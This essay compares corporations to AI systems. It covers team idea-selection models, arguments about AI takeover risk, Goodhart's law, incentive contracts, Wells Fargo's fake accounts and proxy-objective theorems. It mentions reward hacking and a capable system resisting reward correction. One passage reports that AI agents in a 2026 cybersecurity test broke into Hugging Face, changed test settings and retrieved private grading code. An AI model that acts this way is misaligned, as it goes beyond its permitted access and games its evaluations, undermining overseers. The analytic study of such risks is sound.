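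Companies do best at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. Companies do much worse at work that has to go through a single mind. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its best player, but it would have played only about as well as that employee and lost to the world champion.

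The page's other example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the group played far above the level of its average member. But the group had advice from strong young players and plenty of time to analyse, and it still played worse than Kasparov.

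Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three types of system that could far exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts than people do. AISafety.info compares companies with these types and finds them closest to the collective one, although no existing company meets Bostrom's definition. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once, but no number of employees could play great chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

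A commenter on the article was less sure about that limit. People who merely work side by side can't go beyond what one of them could think of, but a group organised cleverly enough might combine ordinary minds into something that works like a greater one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and brains are themselves made of simple neurons. However, neurons exchange signals many times a second, while employees have to explain their thoughts in words.

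### A team that keeps its best idea

In 2018, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, quantified part of this problem. Some tasks, such as thinking of a strategy, are hard to divide, but a team can ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best one. Miles gave each person's idea a random quality score from a bell curve centred on 100. He set the standard deviation at 20, which puts about two thirds of ideas between 80 and 120. He simulated the best idea from teams of different sizes a hundred million times.

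One can also calculate the average directly. If m(n) is the expected highest value among n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the team's best idea averages

100 + 20 × m(n).

For two people, m is 1/√π, or about 0.56, which gives 111. The results for larger teams are below, along with those for a standard deviation of 10 and the figures Miles gave aloud.

| Team size | m(n) | Average best idea, deviation 20 | Average best idea, deviation 10 | Miles's figure |
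|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 106 | 107 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 115 | not given |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 125 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 132 | about 135 |

The figures he gives aloud fit a standard deviation close to 10, so he probably ran the simulation with a different standard deviation from the one he announced. With the announced one, a team gains about twice as much from its size as he said.

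The returns still diminish quickly. Going from 10 people to 100 adds about 19 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 15 more, for ten times as many extra people. Miles left his viewers to work out the average for a team of seven billion, which is about 228. The gains shrink because m(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), which grows extremely slowly. Miles still considered the team of 1,000 superintelligent in a sense. A single person would match its average best idea about once in 1,700 attempts. But somebody on the team has to think of each idea, so the team can never have one that no human could think of.

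The scores don't measure value directly, so an idea that scores 150 isn't necessarily worth 50% more than one that scores 100. In some businesses, a slightly better strategy wins the whole market, so even small gains from a larger team matter a great deal.

Miles thought the model overestimated companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variance in quality comes from things everyone in the company shares, such as training, the best of 1,000 ideas averages about 146 instead of 165.

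The company also has to recognise the best idea. If the manager who chooses misjudges each idea by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 20, that error alone lowers the average to 146. If the colleagues are also similar, the average falls to about 126, which is less than ten independent people would achieve with a perfect judge.

Some errors of judgement are also systematic. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. A commentator took move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, for a mistake, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move. Miles argued that a company of human players would never have made it, because the people in charge would have rejected it if anyone had suggested it.

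He granted that judging an idea is often easier than having it. Anyone can tell that a rocket is badly designed when it explodes, but finding out that way is expensive, and judging the blueprint takes nearly the same skills as drawing it. This limit is less strict than he made it sound, because companies can often test ideas they don't understand. A firm can try a thousand chemicals on a disease and sell the one that works, even if nobody knows why it works. The limit applies mainly to plans a company can try only once.

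One of his examples is out of date. Miles cited the video game StarCraft as a strategy game at which people still beat machines, and said a company could win only by hiring the best human players. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten a leading professional 5–0, and later that year AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A company that wanted to win at StarCraft today would use a program, just as Arbital's company would at Go. Miles had assumed for simplicity that companies don't use AI. Without that assumption, a company's best idea doesn't have to come from a person.

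### Speed

Miles also distinguished two meanings of speed. Throughput is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A box of computer discs sent by post can carry far more data per day than a dial-up connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive instead of arriving almost at once. Companies are like the box of discs. They can get through far more work than a person, but they can't react faster than the people in them and usually react more slowly.

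Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of thought, of which 900 can be shared out and 100 must happen in order because each step depends on the one before. A hundred people would need 100 + 900/100 = 109 hours, and a million would still need slightly more than 100. One mind that thought fifty times faster than a person would finish the whole project in 20 hours. The Arbital page makes the same point about companies and adds that a fast enough AI could act before people or other companies had time to respond.

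Miles thought companies are fairly controllable in large part because they are slow enough that even governments can sometimes keep up with them. Stross was more pessimistic about governments, but both expected something faster to be harder to control.

### Mistakes, self-improvement and consistent goals

Companies also make mistakes that outsiders can see. Arbital borrows the idea of efficiency from finance, where a share price is efficient if nobody can reliably predict whether it is too high or too low. Large companies' share prices are efficient in this sense, but their decisions are not. When managers do something stupid, outsiders notice and the price falls. An employee can often see a better strategy than the one the company is following. People can therefore anticipate and outmanoeuvre a company unless it has made a secret discovery. They could not outmanoeuvre a machine in this way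 if its plans had no flaws they could see.

Companies could gain some of the market's accuracy by letting their staff bet on outcomes, such as whether a product will be ready on time. According to the page, extremely few do, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. The page presents this as a sign that companies have little interest in improving how they think. Companies also can't do much to improve their employees' brains, which do most of the thinking, and attempts to improve decisions often just add bureaucracy. An AI might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, run larger versions of itself and cooperate perfectly with its copies. This comparison somewhat understates companies' ability to improve themselves. They invented the assembly line and modern accounting software, and some now build AI systems that help design the next ones.

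A company's goals are also less consistent than those of the paperclip maximiser. Theorists have proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score. Arbital notes that neither companies nor people meet these conditions. A board of directors can violate them even when each director is perfectly consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. Suppose three directors have to choose between plans A, B and C:

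| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A three-member board can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. If it has already adopted A, it would pay a consultant a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to return to A, where it started. Companies usually avoid this by letting one person decide, but that person has their own interests. For example, an executive may reject a profitable plan because it could land them in court.

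Arbital also argues that companies pursue only some of the goals that instrumental convergence predicts, and only some of the time. They often try to survive, but sometimes their executives are just lazy in the face of competition. Stross's figures are consistent with this. He said that a typical company in the S&P 500 share index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. Some of those that disappeared had agreed to takeovers that made their shareholders rich, which would be a strange choice if survival were their main goal.

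A company's inconsistency is only limited reassurance, because it needs to be just consistent enough to make the decision at hand. In 1984, DuPont's departments disagreed, but the company still made a harmful decision that was consistent with its financial interests.

### Members who would refuse

The people inside a company are also a safeguard, because they would not let it destroy them. Arbital gives the example of tobacco companies, which have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but whose staff would object to being turned into paperclips. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once, though one can just about imagine a board talking itself into it.

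The law can restrain a company by punishing its managers as well as the company itself. If a company murdered a rival's chief executive, it might gain a great deal, but the gains would go mostly to shareholders, while the people who arranged the murder would face prison. The company would also need other people to keep dealing with it. The rival companies, governments, customers and suppliers around it all think at human speed, and some are more powerful than it is.

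This safeguard works well against harms that would reach the members themselves, which is a good explanation of why no company has tried to exterminate humanity. It works poorly against harms that fall on other people, so it gives no reason to expect companies to protect them. Staff at the tobacco companies and DuPont, for example, stayed in their jobs.

Arbital's comparison also has a weakness, because it sets real companies against a machine that by definition is superhuman and wants to kill everyone. It shows that a paperclip maximiser would be much more dangerous than a company, but not that anyone will build one. The page is worded fairly carefully on this point, and says that its differences matter only to the extent that one accepts them. Still, nobody can infer the safety of superintelligence from the safety of companies. Someone who says that companies are the real danger also has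 to show that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

### The record of companies as evidence

In an August 2022 post on AI Impacts, Katja Grace used corporations as a counterexample to the standard argument for AI risk. If the argument were sound, she reasoned, it would apply to companies too, and with companies the result is "something like the current world". Companies seek power and cause problems, but their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad to have them, and other organised groups keep the problems more or less under control.

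A small calculation shows how far this evidence reaches. Consider the principle that any goal-directed system with more ability than an individual and different aims will sooner or later take control. Suppose someone gives this principle a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, they think there was a 90% chance that companies would have taken over by now, and if it is false, a 5% chance. Companies have not taken over, so the principle's probability falls to

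(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095,

or a little under 10%. Now consider the narrower principle that a system will take control if it is more capable than everybody else put together. No company has ever been in that position, so the record of companies leaves its probability exactly where it was.

Grace's example therefore defeats the simplest argument for AI risk, but not versions that rely on the differences Arbital lists, provided those differences are large enough to matter.

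Grace doubted that they were. She pointed out that seizing the world would take enormous resources, so for most goals it isn't worth attempting. In one of her scenarios, superintelligent AIs try to increase Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People buy huge quantities of things and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never seems to be the best way to increase sales. The scenario depends on the AIs continuing to respect the law when they could get away with breaking it. Companies respect the law in large part because they fear punishment. Grace concluded that an existential catastrophe from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

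Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each company employs only a small share of the world's people, and as it grows it spends more effort coordinating them, because they want different things. AI has no known ceiling of this kind. They also argued that people will keep building more capable systems until one can take over, rather than asking whether a system slightly cleverer than a person could. On this version, the long and mostly peaceful history of companies describes an early stage that AI can move past but companies can't. The argument is convincing about companies, but its conclusion about AI depends on the separate assumption that our methods of control will improve more slowly than the systems do.

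Some critics think governments are a fairer comparison than corporations because they are more powerful, and governments have a much worse record. They have built thousands of nuclear weapons and come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people and brought disaster on them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. It is unclear whether this record supports or weakens the argument for AI risk.

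Governments are also part of the reason companies have been fairly safe. No government would let a company keep nuclear missiles, though some companies might well want them. The companies Grace observed behaving well had to obey a stronger power, so it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that large organisations are safe without mentioning governments.

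## The economics of measured objectives enters alignment research (2018–2022)

Katja Grace and her critics disagreed about whether the record of companies shows that AI is safe. From 2018, several AI researchers instead used economic research on employment to understand what goes wrong when a machine has an incomplete objective. Employment contracts mention only part of what matters, and economists had spent decades studying how employers get good work despite this and how they fail.

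### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated in 1995) collects examples of rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. An American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but usually kept quiet when they received too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also hoped its pay rises would produce good work, but they produced good attendance instead. The best workers got 5% and nearly everyone else got 4%, while anyone who was absent or late three times in six months got no rise.

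In another example, Broward County in Florida paid psychiatrists $325 for examining an elderly or disabled person if they judged the person incapacitated, and $125 if they did not. Of the 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. This proves less than Kerr implies, because people may start such proceedings mainly when somebody is plainly unwell. To tell whether the fees affected the findings, one would need figures from a county that paid the same fee either way.

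Kerr blamed these failures partly on managers' fascination with simple numbers. He also suspected hypocrisy, since some managers may be getting the behaviour they want while claiming to want something else. His list of common follies includes firms hoping for environmental responsibility while rewarding quarterly earnings.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so rewards that look inconsistent can be sensible. If employees' professional pride already serves one goal, for example, an employer may do well to reward only the other. This would not work for a machine that learns only from its reward, because it has no other motive to pursue the unrewarded goal.

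Goodhart's law also dates from 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart coined it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. It holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. In the original wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later recalled it as a throwaway line. The conference paper, reprinted as Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), describes Britain's troubles with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971. The oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old statistical relationships anyway, but Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the quantities the authorities had targeted.

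The insurance company's measure was poor from the start, because complaints never revealed overpayments. Goodhart warned that even a good measure can become unreliable. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this warning to a program that is trained on honest data and then used on people who can alter their details at a known cost. For instance, a lender's program might learn that people with several bank accounts repay their loans, and applicants would then open more accounts. Hennessy and Goodhart propose judging each candidate formula by the data people would supply if they knew the lender was using it.

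### Jobs that are only partly measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explained why employers often avoid paying by results even when they could. Schools can measure test scores but not curiosity, so a bonus for test scores may lead teachers to neglect curiosity.

The effect can be severe. Suppose an employee divides ten hours between two tasks, and the value of her work is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each. Her employer can measure only the first task.

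| Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

On a flat wage she has no reason to prefer either task, so she is willing to split her ten hours evenly if her employer asks, and she produces 5, the square root of 5 × 5. If the employer adds a commission for the measured task, however small, she earns more for every hour she moves to it, so she spends all ten hours there and produces 0. A bigger commission doesn't help, because even if it persuaded her to work twenty hours, she would spend them all on the measured task, and the square root of 20 × 0 is still 0.

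Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a more general result about a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, and an hour is equally tiring whatever the builder spends it on, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

The result assumes that the builder is willing to put in some hours without a bonus and that the unmeasured part of the job is essential. If the value of the employee's work were just her total hours, a commission that raised her hours from 10 to 14 would raise the value by the same amount.

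Employers have options besides a flat wage, such as giving the two tasks to different people. Two employees who specialise, with ten hours each, produce √(10 × 10) = 10, the same as two who split their time. But the employer can now safely pay a commission to the one with the measurable job. If she responds by working fourteen hours, the value rises to about 11.8. Employers can also forbid distractions, such as selling rival products on the side.

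Owners can instead hand over the business to the person running it, who then also gains or loses from its long-term condition. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, firms like McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept what remained after costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay.

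Economists can explain why companies don't always run themselves to maximise a number. But the company as a whole is in much the same position as the employee on commission, because its owners can easily measure profit but can hardly measure the health of its neighbours.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

For years the American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches by how many accounts and other products they sold to each customer, and urged staff to aim for eight per household. This was a reasonable proxy objective, because people who choose to do all their banking in one place tend to be loyal and profitable. But staff under pressure could also meet the target by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

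In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that Wells Fargo staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over such practices, and it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of suspect accounts to about 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

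The fake accounts earned Wells Fargo very little, about $2.4 million in customer fees according to the regulator's 2016 figures. DuPont harmed its neighbours by competently pursuing its own profit, whereas Wells Fargo's staff pursued a target that ended up hurting the bank as well as its customers. "Capitalism maximises profit" is therefore a poor explanation of the fake accounts. Kerr's suspicion of hypocrisy may still apply to the bank's executives, who boasted to investors about how many products each customer had. The bank abolished sales targets for branch staff in 2016, a remedy that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

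### Whether the law requires companies to maximise profit

American law has no general statute requiring companies to maximise returns to shareholders. People who compare companies to AI often say that the law imposes this duty, as if legislators had written an objective function for companies, but that is at best half true. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that no such statute exists but say that a Delaware case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), set a clear precedent for the duty.

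The case was narrower than that. The founder and the chief executive of Craigslist controlled the company and had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's culture of public service. The court ruled that directors of an ordinary business company can't use such a defence for a purpose that openly rejects making the company more valuable to its shareholders.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law treats benefiting shareholders as a company's purpose but doesn't require directors to choose the most profitable option. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally won't second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. Courts also accept quite loose versions of the long-term justification that Kuipers described, for example when companies give to charity. The US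 Supreme Court observed in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

Many U.S. states have statutes that let directors consider employees and communities. Since 2013 Delaware has let companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. British directors must promote the success of the company for its members while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. A 2019 Canadian law lists similar interests but says only that directors "may consider" them.

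DuPont's directors could therefore have bought the incinerator without breaking the law. The pressure to maximise profit comes mostly from investors who can replace the board, from takeovers and from pay that rises with the share price. Reformers who want companies to behave differently would have to change these incentives, because the law already leaves directors a good deal of freedom.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

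In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, to a contract with gaps. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

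Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People can't foresee every situation, and describing the ones they do foresee takes effort. Courts can't verify some things, just as engineers can't express some things as a reward. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. In one early case, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect points by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

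Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because law and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. If she broke it, her employer might charge her or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

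Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can work out for itself what the people around it would consider wrong, as the worker does. They think programming a community's norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would also fail, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need.

This was a distant prospect in 2018. Language models have since learned a great deal about norms from human writing, and a current one would know that it shouldn't break the vase. But the worker also had wages and a reputation to lose by breaking it. An AI has neither, so its training has to give it some other reason to act on what it knows.

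Companies show a further weakness in this solution. DuPont was also subject to courts, regulators and public opinion, and no executive needed a contract to know that poisoning tap water was wrong. The norm had little effect for decades because the people who could have enforced it depended on DuPont for the facts. Norms fill the gaps in a contract much better when somebody is likely to notice a violation.

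The paper also draws lessons from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A self-driving car has to be both fast and considerate to other drivers, but only speed is easy to reward, so the designer may need to reward speed less strongly than seems ideal. The equivalent of handing over the business would be to reward a system for the broader results of its work. For example, a program that labels photographs on a social network could receive more reward when the network grows and less when its mistakes cause bad publicity. This would align the program more closely with the company that runs it, but the company may neglect other people's interests.

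Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI's goals conflict with its designer's whenever the written reward differs from what the designer really wants, even though the AI gets its goals from the designer, whereas workers bring their own to a job. A capable system might then resist having its reward corrected. An employer who needs to correct a contract can pay the worker to accept a new one, but it is unclear what a designer could offer an AI.

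### Optimisers and the edge of the rules

Society also restrains companies with explicit rules. LaCroix and Bengio argue that a system that maximises something under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what those rules permit. A small linear programme, in which the objective and the limits are all straight-line formulas, shows why.

Suppose a factory makes x tonnes of paint and y tonnes of varnish a day, and its profit in thousands of pounds is 3x + 2y. Its machines can handle 10 tonnes in total, so x + y ≤ 10. Each tonne of paint releases 2 kg of a pollutant and each tonne of varnish releases 1 kg. The law allows 14 kg a day, so 2x + y ≤ 14. The permitted combinations form a four-sided shape with these corners:

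| Paint (tonnes) | Varnish (tonnes) | Pollutant (kg) | Profit (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 24 |

From any point inside the shape, the factory could make slightly more of something and earn more, so the best point lies on the boundary. In a linear programme like this one, at least one corner is always among the best points. Here the best corner is 4 tonnes of paint and 6 of varnish, which uses up the legal limit exactly. If legislators set the limit at 14 kg by mistake and the pollutant is harmful above 12, the factory will still emit the full 14. A firm that set its output by habit might never come near the limit.

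If the limit rises by a kilogram to 15 kg, the factory makes 5 tonnes of each product and earns 25, so the law's shadow price is £1,000 a day per kilogram. The owners could profitably spend anything less than that on lobbying for the extra kilogram. LaCroix and Bengio cite real companies' lobbying against regulations as evidence that the rules do constrain them.

The argument fails if something else limits the company before the law does. If the law allowed 25 kg, the factory would make 10 tonnes of paint and release only 20 kg, because its machines would be at capacity. The argument can also fail when profit follows a curve, because profit may peak below the legal limit. A monopolist whose profit is 80Q − Q² will make 40 units, so a limit of 60 will make no difference. LaCroix and Bengio mention such exceptions only for non-convex problems, but this simple quadratic problem is convex. Firms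 may also stay well below a limit if they can't control their emissions precisely and the fine for exceeding it is large.

LaCroix and Bengio also argue that regulation should rely more on broad principles and less on precise rules. Their evidence comes from AI, where programs built from explicit rules did badly at tasks that people perform by intuition, such as translation. Deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples, did much better. One could in principle rewrite a common type of network as a list of simple rules, but the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Good conduct also seems to depend on intuition, so they expect short lists of rules to capture it badly.

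This is a good reason to doubt that rules alone can define good conduct, but a weaker reason to expect principles to do better. Deep learning succeeded partly because it had enormous numbers of examples. A regulator who tells firms to act in the public interest has nothing comparable, although judges who study past cases come closer. Systems can also exploit objectives that were learned from examples. When developers train an AI to score well on a model of human approval, it may find answers that the model mistakenly rates highly.

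One of LaCroix and Bengio's own examples supports the same point. They write that, by convention, Canadians may drive about 10 km per hour faster than the posted limit. A driver who knows this can treat 110 as the limit instead of 100, so the unwritten rule sets a limit too.

They concede that clear rules make decisions more consistent and leave less room for corruption. Principles seem most useful for harms that nobody can list in advance. For a harm that an inspector can measure, such as PFOA in drinking water, a precise limit is probably better, because it gives the company less to argue about.

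### What happens to anything the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when leaving something out of an objective is ruinous. In its model, people care about L features of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point a robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. The robot's proxy objective increases with J of these features, where J is less than L, and omits the rest.

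They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. Anyone who checked early on would have found the proxy working well.

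Their first theorem is that if the robot eventually settles in one state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If a feature were higher, the robot could lower it further to improve the proxy. This may be tolerable if the lowest possible level isn't too bad.

The second theorem gives the conditions that guarantee a disaster. For any level of human welfare u, however low, there is a set of achievable states in which people have at least u. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Optimizing any incomplete proxy as far as possible then eventually brings welfare down to any given u or lower, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, disaster is no longer guaranteed.

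For example, let m be a measured feature and n an omitted one, with m + n ≤ 10, and let welfare be −e⁻ᵐ − e⁻ⁿ. Both m and n can be negative.

| m | n | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |

Each unit the robot takes from n does more damage than the last, and the loss has no limit. If n couldn't fall below zero, the loss would stop at −1. If welfare were m + n, a unit of m would replace each unit lost from n, so a robot that wasted nothing would do no harm however long it ran. The set of acceptable states would then stretch to infinity, so it wouldn't be compact.

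The model's most questionable assumption, when applied to companies, is that the robot can always gain something by sacrificing more of an omitted feature. The polluting firms in the earlier market example stopped at 80 units because they had run out of buyers who would cover their costs, and they had nothing to gain from further damage to their neighbours' health. A machine that could turn almost any material into paperclips would fit the model much better. The theorem therefore explains why an extremely capable AI with an incomplete goal would be dangerous, and why most companies stop far short of ruining everything they ignore.

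Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. One is to make the robot leave all the omitted features unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect features that nobody has listed. The other is to keep updating the objective. If the robot wastes nothing, people can have it pursue whatever they currently care about most relative to the resources it takes, and change the objective before the side effects outweigh the gains. In the social network example, people would stop the robot when all four features reached 5.

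Updating a robot's objective works only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react and doesn't stop them from making the update. Regulators face the same difficulties with companies, which can move faster than the courts, as Uber did, and lobby against changes to the rules.

These results came from simplified models, at a time when AI systems were far less capable. By 2026, AI agents were making great efforts to influence or understand their scores. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

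### Aligned with the operator or with society

A company that fixed all these problems would have an AI that did what the company wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment, meaning that the system's goals are consistent with its operator's. Social alignment means that they are consistent with society's goals, taking into account everyone the system affects. The two differ mainly in how they treat externalities, which an operator can ignore.

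The same program can fail at direct alignment or social alignment, depending on what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit imagine that Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users' politics more polarised. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants but failing at social alignment.

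We can sort the corporate cases the same way. If we treat Wells Fargo as the operator and its staff as the system, the fake accounts were largely a failure of direct alignment. DuPont's pollution was a failure of social alignment. Better direct alignment would not have helped the people of West Virginia, because an AI that faithfully served DuPont's financial interests in 1984 might well have advised against the incinerator.

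Social alignment is harder to define, because members of society disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable conditions, no method except dictatorship can always combine people's rankings into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which people broadly agree, even if those rankings are incomplete. Society may broadly agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. A firm's AI can take customers from a rival and still be socially aligned, because most societies accept that kind of harm.

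This makes the idea workable, but the standard therefore does not settle many of the most disputed choices. It also depends on people knowing what a system is doing. Korinek and Balwit suggest compulsory impact assessments for some AI projects, modelled on those that governments require before anyone builds an airport or a pipeline.

Until recently, society set rules for the people and companies that operate AI and relied on them to control their systems. That is enough only if the operators follow the rules and can control the systems. Korinek and Balwit think neither is certain, so they also want rules that apply directly to AI systems. Such rules may sometimes be easier to enforce than rules for people. An inspector can check a lending program for bias by running thousands of test applications through it, which was never possible with a loan officer.

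## Markets, bureaucracies and language models as one family (2022–2026)

Most of the writers discussed so far called companies or markets a kind of AI. From 2022, several others reversed the comparison and called AI a kind of market or bureaucracy. Someone who thinks of a company as a rogue AI asks what goal it is pursuing, while someone who thinks of a language model as a kind of market asks what information it loses and who is harmed by the loss.

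The idea has a precedent in AI's early history. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) describes how, in January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tested a theorem-proving program while they were still waiting for their computer. Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program or its memory. They proved the theorems by following their cards. Simon had trained as a political scientist and written a book on administration. Instead of "artificial intelligence", he and Newell preferred the name "complex information processing", which applies to offices as well as computers.

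### Seduction, command and scavenging

*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig 2022) treats all three as inventions for handling more data than one mind can manage. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that they first reduce the world to a narrow format, such as pixels, prices or ticked boxes on a form, and then find patterns in what remains. In his view, markets, junior officials and machine learning don't explain those patterns, though senior officials can add some understanding. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the rain or show what does. Johannes Kepler discovered that the planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained why two thirds of a century later.

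This description fits prices better than it fits the people who set them. A trader who bids up tin because a mine has flooded knows the cause, even though the price doesn't show it. The description is also outdated for machines. Danzig wrote that only humans had insight into causes and that AI almost entirely lacked the ability to form concepts, which is hard to reconcile with models that prove open conjectures. Models can also now read a claimant's letter, not just the boxes she ticked, though they still depend on what somebody has recorded.

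Markets, bureaucracies and machines get their data differently. Markets reward people for acting on what they know, which reveals it to others. Hayek's example is a shipper who profits from knowing about half-empty steamers. Bureaucracies require people to report information, through tax returns and land registers. Machines have had to use whatever data the other two collected, or simulate it. Danzig thought that even a superintelligence would be helpless without information about the people it was trying to control, so he wanted those who worry about powerful machines to worry equally about data. This limit is weaker for current AI agents, because those with internet access can search for the information they need and those with a budget can pay people for it.

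He also expected some complaints about AI to fade. People once found markets and bureaucracies artificial and dehumanising, and now hardly notice them. He expected complaints about opacity to last longer, but thought they often conceal a different grievance. Callers stuck in an automated telephone menu, for example, are angry because it can't understand them, and don't usually want to know how it works.

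### Supervising machines like junior officials

Engineers normally test a machine against a specification, approve it, and then check mainly for wear. Danzig thought this would fail for machines that keep changing and meet situations nobody foresaw. Governments have long managed employees who do the same. They train and examine junior officials, put them on probation, audit their work, and then promote or remove them. He proposed treating machines the same way, with supervisors who continuously review their records and widen or withdraw their permissions accordingly.

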